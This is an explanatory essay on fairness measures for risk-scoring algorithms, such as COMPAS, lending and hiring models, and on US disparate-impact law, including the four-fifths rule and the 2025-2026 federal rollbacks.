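Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate. The arrest records may be skewed, or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier wrong. Suppose people who were abused as children reoffend more often, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. The board's prediction may be correct, but its decision adds to the harm somebody else did to them, which Hellman calls compounding injustice.

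### One threshold, two error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates can differ widely between groups even when everyone faces the same standard. Suppose a bank knows each applicant's true risk of default, which is either 10 or 40 percent, and refuses anyone whose risk is above 20 percent.

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 10 percent risk, all accepted | 50 | 80 |
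| Applicants with a 40 percent risk, all refused | 50 | 20 |
| Reliable borrowers in the whole group | 75 | 84 |
| Reliable borrowers whom the bank refuses | 30 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |

The bank treats Green and Blue applicants with the same risk the same way, but it refuses a far larger share of reliable Green borrowers than of reliable Blue borrowers because more Green applicants are in the riskier class.

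Corbett-Davies and Goel judge fairness at the margin, by whether the bank stops lending to Green and Blue applicants at the same level of risk. An error rate also counts people who are nowhere near the threshold, so it largely reflects how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

To lower the Green false positive rate to 14 percent, the bank would have to lend to about 32 of the 50 high-risk Green applicants while still refusing all 20 Blue applicants with the same risk. About 13 of those 32 would default.

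Corbett-Davies and Goel did a similar calculation for violent crime in Broward County, where police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for a violent offence. They assumed society would accept jailing four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies jailing defendants whose risk is above 25 percent. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would then be to jail white defendants above a risk of 17 percent and Black defendants only above 31 percent. (The paper prints these two thresholds the other way round, but its discussion, in which white defendants face the stricter rule, makes sense only in this order.) The court would jail some white defendants whose risk it would otherwise tolerate and release some Black defendants it would otherwise jail. If violent offenders mostly harm people in their own communities, Black neighbourhoods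 would suffer most of the extra crime.

A court could also equalize the false positive rates by making its predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants and gave them all the average score. When the rates matched, the chance that the scores ranked a Black defendant with a new violent arrest above one without had fallen from 76 to 57 percent. Guessing achieves 50 percent, so a court using these scores would be jailing people largely by chance.

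Idaho legislators considered a bill in 2019 that would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups. The bill, which Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues mention in a longer version of the paper, did not pass.

Because of infra-marginality, unequal error rates do not prove unequal treatment if equal treatment means applying one threshold to everyone's estimated risk. Defenders of equal error rates can reject that definition. The 30 reliable Green borrowers would have repaid, but the bank refused them because they resembled people who would not. Grant calls this kind of problem "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who are trustworthy find it harder to prove it.

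Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a more general principle. People who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or sex. The dispute is then about which feature justifies the outcome. If the feature is what defendants would do if released, two people who would both stay out of trouble should face the same risk of jail. If the feature is the danger they pose on the available evidence, a single threshold for everyone is fair.

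A judge cannot know what a defendant will do, which favours using the single threshold in an individual case. But a county choosing a tool for thousands of defendants can estimate in advance how many innocent people the tool will flag in each group, so the county cannot treat a difference between groups as an accident.

The single threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and proposes instead studying how automated decisions change people's welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Long argues that the threshold should differ between groups if mistakes harm one group more. Excessive bail, for example, may be a heavier burden on an already disadvantaged group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that one threshold is not always best.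 For example, a bank might set different lending standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

Aziz Huq would widen the comparison to include victims, since much violent crime is between people of the same race. On that view, a tool might be acceptable if it did more good than harm to Black residents as a whole. Hellman replies that the relevant comparison is between the Black and white people whom the tool scores, because safer streets do not compensate a person who was jailed by mistake.

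Better prediction would help on either view. Hellman suggests allowing race to determine which other facts a model uses. For example, housing instability might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants.

### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden tried to find out which of the competing measures fairness really requires. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven that researchers have proposed and tests them with one argument:

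1. If a perfectly fair method of prediction can violate a measure, fairness does not require that measure.
2. The method in the coin case below is perfectly fair.
3. It violates ten of the eleven measures.
4. Fairness therefore does not require any of those ten.

In the coin case, each person receives a random weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The method uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5, ignoring the room.

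Room A happens to have 12 people whose coins are labeled with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins are labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, so that 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
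| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct among predictions of tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The method violates demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and equality of Hellman's ratio, which is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. The impossibility theorem cannot explain these violations, because the base rates are equal. The predictions are worse in room B because its coins are closer to fair and so harder to call correctly. But nobody in room B has grounds to complain about the method, since it used every label in the same way and no other method could be expected to do better.

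Calibration is the only criterion that holds in this example, since 60 percent of people with a score of 0.6 would get heads in either room. Hedden also defends calibration by arguing that if a score of 0.7 meant a 70 percent risk for one group and a 50 percent risk for another, anyone relying on it would be treating people differently because of their group.

Hedden says that calibration is "perhaps" necessary for fairness, but does not claim that it is enough. A violation of the other measures might still be evidence that something is wrong. A fair prediction can also lead to an unfair decision, and the remedy may then be to change something other than the prediction. Hedden compares this to a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour. If the charge falls hardest on poor people, the city could keep it and cut their taxes.

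COMPAS has a clearer problem with sex than with race by the standard of equal meaning. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that, in the Broward County data, women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60 percent of the time. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five. To fix this, the model would have to take sex into account. Hedden recognizes that calibration may conflict with the rule that a model must ignore group membership and, if forced to choose, would keep calibration.

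### Are people like coins?

The most direct published reply to Hedden comes from Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and two co-authors, who accept that his argument is valid but deny that it covers most machine learning (Hertweck, 2023, *People are not coins*). Someone can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so a model has to judge people from data about others. For predictions of that kind, the measures Hedden rejects might still be necessary.

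Hedden partly anticipates this. The second version of the case takes any calibrated model of real behaviour, such as reoffending, and randomly assigns the people it scores to two rooms. The model may violate the same ten measures, even though it learned from many people and is not unfair to anyone because of their room. This seems to answer the complaint about data from others, but it does not address the complaint that the rooms are arbitrary.

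Race is not arbitrary in that way. Lazar and Stone, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argue that a group's history can create reasons to care about a model's performance that would not apply in every imaginable world. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. A disadvantaged group can often ask for better predictions, but people in room B could not, because no better ones exist.

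Hellman also doubts that equal meaning is mainly about fairness. She imagines a professor whose exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether this is unfair to men depends on whether the errors raise or lower their grades, and the difference in accuracy doesn't show which. If the exam were equally accurate for both, the professor would know how far to trust a grade without knowing the student's sex. But that concerns what the professor should believe, while fairness usually concerns how people are treated.

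Two other critics question calibration itself. Hu points out that unless a score is perfectly accurate, one calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every group those people belong to, so the same score can still mean different things for different groups. Eva instead proposes that differences in average scores between groups should match differences in their base rates. Hedden's coin example does not refute this requirement, because the average score and the base rate are both 50 percent in each room.

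### A calibrated score can still discriminate

Whoever chooses a score's inputs can use it to discriminate while keeping it calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants and bases its scores on neighbourhood alone. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 Green applicants live in the south of a town and 900 of 1,000 Blue applicants live in the north. In both groups, 5 percent of people with steady incomes default, as do 45 percent of those with unsteady incomes. Half the applicants in the south have steady incomes, compared with 90 percent in the north.

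The bank knows every applicant's income but scores applicants only by postcode. Everyone in the south gets a score of 0.25 and everyone in the north gets 0.09. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 25 percent of the Green applicants who score 0.25 would default, as would 25 percent of the Blue applicants with the same score.

If the bank refuses everyone with a score above 0.20, it refuses 90 percent of Green applicants and 10 percent of Blue ones. It turns away 450 Green applicants with steady incomes, who have a 5 percent risk, and lends to 90 Blue applicants with a 45 percent risk. If the scores used income, the bank would refuse 46 percent of Green applicants and 14 percent of Blue ones. Those scores would also be calibrated, so a calibration test cannot distinguish the honest bank from the dishonest one.

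A model that leaves out important inputs can produce a result close to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a developer could cause this through carelessness. Sorting risk scores into "low", "medium" and "high" can also conceal discrimination, because a court could set the threshold for "high" at a lower risk for one group and the categories could still pass a calibration test.

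A defender of equal meaning can reply that calibration was never supposed to be sufficient, which is Hedden's own position. But the standard then needs a second rule, such as a duty to use the relevant information available. To check that rule, an auditor would need to know what information the bank had left out, as well as the scores and outcomes.

### Better than the people it replaces

Equal error and equal meaning judge a model by an ideal. A more practical position judges it by the likely alternative:

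1. If no model makes the decision, a person will.
2. People are biased too.
3. If a model is less biased and at least as accurate, it wrongs fewer people.
4. A model that is less biased than the human baseline is therefore acceptable.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, scholars including Lobel and Sunstein argue that algorithmic decisions promote fairness because they reduce bias. Each field needs its own test of whether models are less biased than the judges, loan officers or recruiters who work in it. The moral question is whether being less biased than people would make a model's remaining bias acceptable.

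A model's bias is not acceptable merely because it is smaller than the existing system's, if that system is itself unjust. Suppose loan officers refuse 40 percent of Green applicants and 10 percent of equally reliable Blue ones, and a new model refuses 30 and 10 percent. The model still refuses 20 in every 100 Green applicants for no good reason, compared with 30 under the officers. That improvement justifies preferring the model to the officers, but not keeping the remaining bias if the bank could remove it at a reasonable cost. Step 4 therefore needs to compare the model with the best practical alternative rather than with past practice.

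Comparing a model with the officers also requires a measure of bias. The model might have a smaller gap between groups in false positive rates than the officers but a larger gap in positive predictive value. People who favour comparison therefore still have to decide whether to prioritise equal error rates or positive predictions that are equally likely to be correct for each group.

### One model used everywhere

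A model repeats the same mistake where different loan officers would make different ones. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman 2021) examines what happens when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the argument with a model that learns to refuse people named Jamila because a few borrowers with that name happened to default. Creel and Hellman think an arbitrary refusal is not morally troubling in itself, but can become so when every lender relies on the same model or data, because a reliable borrower named Jamila then cannot get a loan anywhere.

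An average error rate doesn't show how many people are wrongly refused everywhere. Suppose a town has three banks whose loan officers each wrongly refuse 20 percent of reliable borrowers, independently of one another. Only 0.8 percent of reliable borrowers are refused by all three. If the banks replace their officers with one shared model that wrongly refuses 10 percent, each bank makes half as many of these mistakes, but 10 percent of reliable borrowers now can't get a loan from any of them, more than twelve times as many as before.

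Real loan officers are not so independent. If they share a prejudice against Green applicants, they may also refuse the same people everywhere, which would make the rise smaller.

Sharing a model can also harm its users. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that when competing firms all adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any single firm. A second, independent assessment can catch a good candidate whom the first one missed.

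These results are a stronger objection to lenders relying on the same models and data than to using models at all, because lenders could use different ones or have a person reconsider the refusals. The results still change what a comparison between models and human decision-makers should measure. A regulator would need to count how many reliable borrowers every bank rejects, as well as how often each bank is wrong.

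### Blame and the double standard

A bank can discipline a loan officer who turns people away out of prejudice. When a model causes the harm, the developer can blame the data, the bank can blame the developer, and the officer can say that the computer decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Eggert's argument that machines, unlike people, have no moral duties and cannot appreciate the moral aspects of their actions. It also cites Citron's concern that automation can remove a person's chance to challenge a decision and be heard.

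Using a model makes responsibility harder to trace, but people still chose the label, the inputs and the threshold, and a law can hold the institution that uses the model responsible for those choices. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that the Dutch prime minister and the whole cabinet resigned after a scandal over an automated system that accused people of welfare fraud. The resignations came after the harm was done, and an early right of appeal would have helped the accused more.

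Critics who raise objections like these could be accused of holding machines to a higher standard than people. Müller reports that Zerilli and others made this charge in 2019 about demands for explanations, and it can also apply to bias. A critic who rejects a model over a 10-point gap, and so leaves the decision to officers with a 30-point gap, seems to apply a double standard.

It can be fair to hold a model to a higher standard than a person, because a shared model affects more people than a single officer does and may be easier to correct. The developers of the hospital model changed the label it was trained to predict, which removed most of the excess illness they had measured, and nobody can retrain thousands of doctors that way. It is reasonable to expect more of a bank that can reduce a disparity cheaply.

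### Refusing to predict

Some critics would reject a pretrial risk score even if it had equal errors, equal meaning and less bias than any judge. Their argument concerns what the state may do to a person:

1. The state should treat people as responsible agents, who can choose not to commit a crime.
2. A risk score reports how often people with similar records were arrested.
3. Jailing someone because of the score therefore takes away that person's liberty for what other people did.
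4. A more accurate or more equal score would not remove this wrong.

Narayanan calls detention based on risk a form of "precrime" and regards its legitimacy as unsettled. In 2018 a coalition of US civil-rights groups publicly opposed using risk tools in pretrial detention decisions. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* describes a related objection, that the tools do nothing about problems such as homelessness and addiction that can make people miss court. "They don't ask why someone might miss court," one public defender said. In a 2018 survey, more than 80 percent of public defenders believed that the tools made racial disparities worse, which is evidence of distrust among people who know the courts but not a measurement of the disparities.

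The difficulty with step 3 is that judges generalize too. A judge who expects a defendant with three missed hearings to miss a fourth relies on how such people usually behave. If it is wrong to rely on group statistics, removing the software does not end the wrong. Sandra Mayson's 2019 article *Bias In, Bias Out*, which Hellman cites, similarly argues that because of past inequalities in crime and arrests, methods of predicting crime from existing information will produce racial inequality. This would apply to a judge's intuition as much as to COMPAS.

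Critics can reply by limiting their refusal to certain uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing Mayson and Grant, observes that a higher false positive rate for Black prisoners seems unfair if the result is prison but not if the result is helpful services. A court could use the same score to decide who gets a reminder or a lift to the hearing. The ban would then cover jailing people on a prediction, whether a model or a judge made it. Some of the people released would commit crimes that detention would have prevented, and anyone who defends the ban has to accept this or find another way to reduce those crimes.

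Hertweck, who defends group measures of fairness, thinks the duty to treat people as individuals can be overridden, for example when a prediction prevents a greater harm. This makes a total refusal to generalize hard to defend for loans, since a bank would then have to lend to everyone or no one.

### When the institution is the problem

Narayanan's own objection is that the focus on disparities has crowded out other issues. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, the score would still have been hard for defendants to challenge, and courts would still have been using it to help decide whom to jail for crimes they had not committed.

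Another example is hiring software that rates applicants from recorded video interviews, which vendors advertise as having passed bias audits. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether the ratings predict job performance. One tool, Retorio, gave a candidate much higher scores when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the video's background or glasses to the candidate's face. A tool that scored people at random could pass a bias audit, but Narayanan argues that it would still demean applicants by making them perform for a machine. Narayanan also argues that employers use such tools mostly for low-paid jobs, a pattern that measures of one system at a time cannot detect.

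On this view, fixing a model's statistics can distract from a broken institution. But Narayanan also says that public pressure over bias has produced results. Amazon abandoned its recruiting tool, and British police changed a risk tool that raised concerns about people from poorer areas. Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. Reducing a disparity is still worthwhile, because courts and employers will keep making decisions while reformers argue about how to replace them.

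### Where each position draws the line

The four positions give different verdicts on the same tool.

| Position | What crosses the line | COMPAS in Broward County |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error | Innocent people in one group face a clearly higher risk of a false alarm | Crosses it for race, at 45 against 23 percent |
| Equal meaning | The same score stands for clearly different risks | Close to equal for race, but crosses it for sex |
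| Comparison | The model is more biased than the people who would otherwise decide, or shuts more people out everywhere | Unknown without evidence of what judges would have done without the scores |
| Refusal | The state jails people on a prediction, or an institution uses a tool that does not work or that nobody can challenge | Crosses it whenever a score helps to put someone in jail |

Hellman's version of equal error is harder to apply. When the ratio of errors is unequal, it requires the county to find out whether its arrest data are skewed or reflect past injustice. The county would be at fault if it did not look, or if it found such a problem and changed nothing.

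None of the positions specifies a percentage. What counts as "clearly higher" has to depend on how much harm a mistake does, as it did for the juror and the doctor. A gap of five percentage points between two groups in who gets a reminder about a court date may not matter much. The same gap in how often innocent people are jailed would mean jailing 50 more of every 1,000 innocent people in the worse-off group than in the other.

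## The limits set by law

Unlike the moral positions, US employment law has had a numerical threshold for disparities since 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The threshold does not determine whether the process is legal, since an employer can justify a wider gap and can lose a lawsuit over a narrower one. The rule is part of disparate-impact law, which the federal government turned against as a whole in 2025 and 2026, while several states applied that law to automated decisions.

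### Disparate treatment

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, forbids it on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. An employer who sets a stricter threshold for Green applicants commits disparate treatment. An employer who picks postcode as an input to keep Green applicants out also commits it, even if the model is never given anyone's group.

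A model has no intentions, so courts examine the intentions of the people who chose its label, inputs and threshold. Good intentions do not excuse using the trait itself. In 1991 Congress forbade employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, or to use different cut-off scores for different groups. An employer who lowered the threshold for Green applicants to equalize false negative rates would therefore probably break the law, although the equal-error position might recommend the change.

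Many biased models involve no disparate treatment. The developers of the hospital model left race out, and nobody has shown that they meant any harm. If US law covers such cases at all, it does so through disparate impact.

### Disparate impact in three steps

The disparate-impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with performance in the jobs, and both excluded Black applicants and employees more often than white ones. Although the lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII also covers "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

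Even the doctrine's opponents agree on how a case now proceeds. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the way agencies have applied the law, describes three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
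3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

At the first step, workers must point to a particular practice. In *Wards Cove* (1989), an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly nonwhite, while workers in its other jobs were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough, because the workers had to identify which hiring practice had caused it. The practice is easy to name when a model alone decides who gets an interview, but harder when recruiters see the model's score and sometimes overrule it.

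Disparate-impact law therefore sets no maximum gap between groups. It allows even a very large gap if the employer can justify it and cannot avoid it, but not a much smaller one that serves no purpose.

Federal disparate impact law also leaves out much of criminal justice. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the Constitution merely because it burdens one race more than another. A defendant who proved that COMPAS has a higher false positive rate for Black people, the best-known racial gap in error rates, would therefore also need evidence of a discriminatory purpose to have a constitutional claim. Title VI forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including many police departments, but in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under that law.

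### Working the four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose people for interview, and 200 Blue and 100 Green people apply. The model picks 120 of the Blue applicants, or 60 percent, and 45 of the Green applicants, or 45 percent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.75. This is below 0.80, so the agencies would generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact. If the model had picked three more Green applicants, the ratio would have been 0.80.

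The table compares this employer with a very small one and a very large one. The last column gives the gap between the two rates in standard deviations. Chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than two, and US courts have used "two or three" as a rough guide since 1977.

| Employer | Blue applicants selected | Green applicants selected | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
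| Medium | 120 of 200 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Small | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Large | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,200 of 10,000 (42%) | 0.84 | 11 |

The small employer has the worst ratio, but this is almost no evidence of bias. If it had chosen eight of the 20 names at random, one group or the other would have failed the rule 65 percent of the time. The large employer passes the rule, although chance could not plausibly explain its gap. It interviewed 800 fewer Green applicants than it would have if it had interviewed them at the same rate as Blue applicants.

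Tests of statistical significance have the opposite defect, because in a large enough sample they detect gaps that hardly matter. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50 and 49 percent differ by more than four standard deviations. To allow for both problems, the guidelines let agencies act on a smaller difference if it is both statistically and practically significant, and disregard a larger one that rests on small numbers.

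The ratio also depends on whether the employer counts acceptances or rejections. An employer that accepts 98 percent of Blue applicants and 90 percent of Green applicants passes comfortably with a ratio of 0.92, yet it rejects Green applicants at five times the Blue rate.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

In the third step of a disparate-impact case, an applicant used to have to think of another test or interview that would work as well. With models, a developer can train thousands of alternatives on the same data and compare them.

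Computer scientists have found that many models can predict equally well on the same problem while using different inputs and making different mistakes, which they call model multiplicity. Such models can also differ in their disparities. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) reject the common assumption that each prediction problem has one best answer, so that reducing a disparity must reduce accuracy. They conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, another that performs as well with a smaller impact almost always exists.

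The medium-sized employer shows how this can happen. Suppose that 110 of its Blue applicants and 55 of its Green applicants would do the job well. The employer's current model gives weight to unbroken employment. A second model relies more on a sample of each applicant's work.

| | Current model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Blue applicants selected | 120 of 200 (60%) | 114 of 200 (57%) |
| Green applicants selected | 45 of 100 (45%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |
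| Ratio of selection rates | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Selected people who would do well | 135 of 165 | 135 of 165 |
| Good applicants missed | 30 | 30 |
| Correct predictions | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 |

Only the second model passes the four-fifths rule, and the employer gains nothing from the first model's wider gap in selection rates, because the two models perform equally on every measure in the table.

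This room for choice exists because models make mistakes. Two models that are each wrong about 60 of 300 people can disagree about as many as 120 of them, whereas two perfect models would agree about everyone. Predictions of default, re-arrest and job performance are far from perfect, so the room is often considerable, but it has limits. If more Blue than Green applicants really would do the job well, a very accurate model will select more Blue applicants, and no equally accurate alternative can remove the whole gap. A better model "almost always" exists, but it may not be much better.

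Developers are unlikely to find a less discriminatory model by accident. Every choice of data, inputs and training method rules out some models, and a developer who watches only accuracy has no reason to revisit those choices. Black and colleagues therefore want the law to require employers, lenders and landlords to search for a less discriminatory model before they use one with a disparate impact. In court, an employer would have to show at the second step, as part of justifying its model, that it had made a reasonable search. At present the applicant has to find the alternative at the third step, usually without the employer's data or the money and computing power to train models. No court had ruled on such a duty when they wrote.

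### The case against a duty to search

Retraining a scorecard may take minutes, but someone must then validate each serious candidate, document it and check that it works for the purpose. A small employer that rents its model from a vendor cannot retrain it at all. Because there is always another model to try, the law would also have to specify when a developer may stop searching. Black and colleagues reply that developers already build and compare many candidates, that disparity would be one more thing to compare, and that the search need only be reasonable, not exhaustive. This answers the objections well for a vendor or a large bank, but less well for a firm with 20 employees.

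The gains may also vanish when real applicants arrive. Suppose a developer tries 20 models, all with a true gap of 15 percentage points, and tests each on a different sample of 200 Blue and 100 Green applicants. Sampling error moves each measured gap by about six points in either direction. The best-looking model will typically appear to have a gap of only four points, but among real applicants the gap will return to about 15. Developers usually test their models on the same sample, which makes the false improvement smaller but does not remove it. They can guard against it by measuring the chosen model again on fresh data, if they have enough. Solon Barocas, who also worked on *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, has since argued with Benjamin Laufer and Manish Raghavan that, partly for this reason, numbers alone cannot define a less discriminatory model and courts would also need a standard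 of reasonableness.

The legal objection is that comparing models' racial gaps and picking the model with the smallest is itself discrimination, because the developer has chosen a model partly for its racial results. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. In the example, six fewer Blue applicants get interviews under the second model.

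The main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who had earned promotion, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

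Searching for a model before anyone applies is different, because no one has yet passed a test or earned an interview, and the chosen model will apply the same rule to everyone. The Court in *Ricci* accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The ruling favours searching early and makes it risky to replace a model after seeing whom it has selected. But the Court was not considering model selection, and a judge who shares the Justice Department's view of motive could rule against even an early search.

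### What the federal government has withdrawn

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the agencies have been changing their own rules and priorities.

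The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published changes to Regulation B, its rule against lending discrimination, on 22 April 2026, and they took effect on 21 July. The regulation used to recognise an "effects test", which required lenders to justify neutral policies that disproportionately harmed a protected group. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new version removes the test and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise claims based on it. It remains illegal to deliberately use a neutral input as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

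The bank that scored applicants only by postcode still violates Regulation B if it chose postcode in order to exclude Green applicants, but no longer does if it was merely careless. The Fair Housing Act may still cover its mortgages, and state law may cover its other loans.

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, Rouzer (2026) describes the effects test as a long-standing ban on policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The suit also challenges the rule's new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. The new rule stays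 in force unless a court blocks it.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many non-bank lenders, also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported on 7 August.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have built-in biases. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's reading of disparate impact was constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel answered on 9 June 2026 that it was not.

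The EEOC has since withdrawn several of its documents. It rescinded its guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July. In October it voted to rescind 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). On 8 December it voted 2-1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026).

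Lucas argued that the reports had encouraged employers to make decisions based on race and sex, and that investigators could still subpoena the data. Kotagal said that ending the reports would make discrimination harder to prove. At an earlier vote in July, she had said there was no evidence that the reporting caused employers to discriminate, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026). The reports count employees rather than applicants, so they could not show whether a model passes the four-fifths rule, but they helped investigators decide where to look.

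The four-fifths rule is in the 1978 guidelines, and its status is less clear. The EEOC's published timetable scheduled a final decision to rescind the guidelines for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, an item on a business website, reports that the commission voted 2-1 on 8 December to rescind the guidelines. NPR's account of that day's vote on the annual reports does not mention them, so TrustList's report needs confirmation.

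Even if the EEOC rescinded the guidelines, applicants could still sue under Title VII, and employers could still defend themselves by showing that a model is related to the job. But employers would lose an officially approved method of proving it. The EEOC acknowledges that its decision would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Ogletree Deakins thinks courts may also keep using the guidelines' principles, because they reflect Supreme Court precedent and decades of research on testing.

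A separate EEOC proposal could matter more for detecting bias, because it would end employers' duty to keep records that allow an analysis of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Without these records, an applicant might be unable to prove even the first step. Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep the records anyway, since they may need them in their own defence.

### The constitutional argument and the reply

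The Office of Legal Counsel builds its argument on equal treatment:

1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment by the government, not equal results.
2. Almost every job requirement affects some protected group more than another.
3. If a gap exposes employers to costly lawsuits, they will protect themselves by watching racial results and adjusting their decisions, as New Haven did.
4. The government may not pressure private employers into discrimination that it could not practise itself.
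5. Courts should therefore read Title VII as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The opinion draws three limits from this. The applicant must prove that the challenged practice, and not something outside the employer's control, caused the gap. The employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed job-related. The applicant must also identify an alternative that works as well and costs no more, and the employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate.

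Civil-rights groups reject both the premise and the conclusion. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) replies that the law has never punished a statistical gap alone, because an employer is always allowed to justify it. The doctrine protects workers of every race and sex. If a lawsuit removes a pointless credit check, for example, everyone with poor credit benefits. The Center adds that a Justice Department opinion cannot remove a doctrine that Congress put into the statute. Crowell agrees that the opinion lacks the force of law but expects employers to use its arguments in court.

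*Ricci* is good evidence for the third step, because a city withheld promotions to avoid a lawsuit. In 2015 the Supreme Court also warned that disparate-impact liability without safeguards could lead to quotas. But in the same case the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and in *Ricci* it protected the firefighters without striking down the law on disparate impact.

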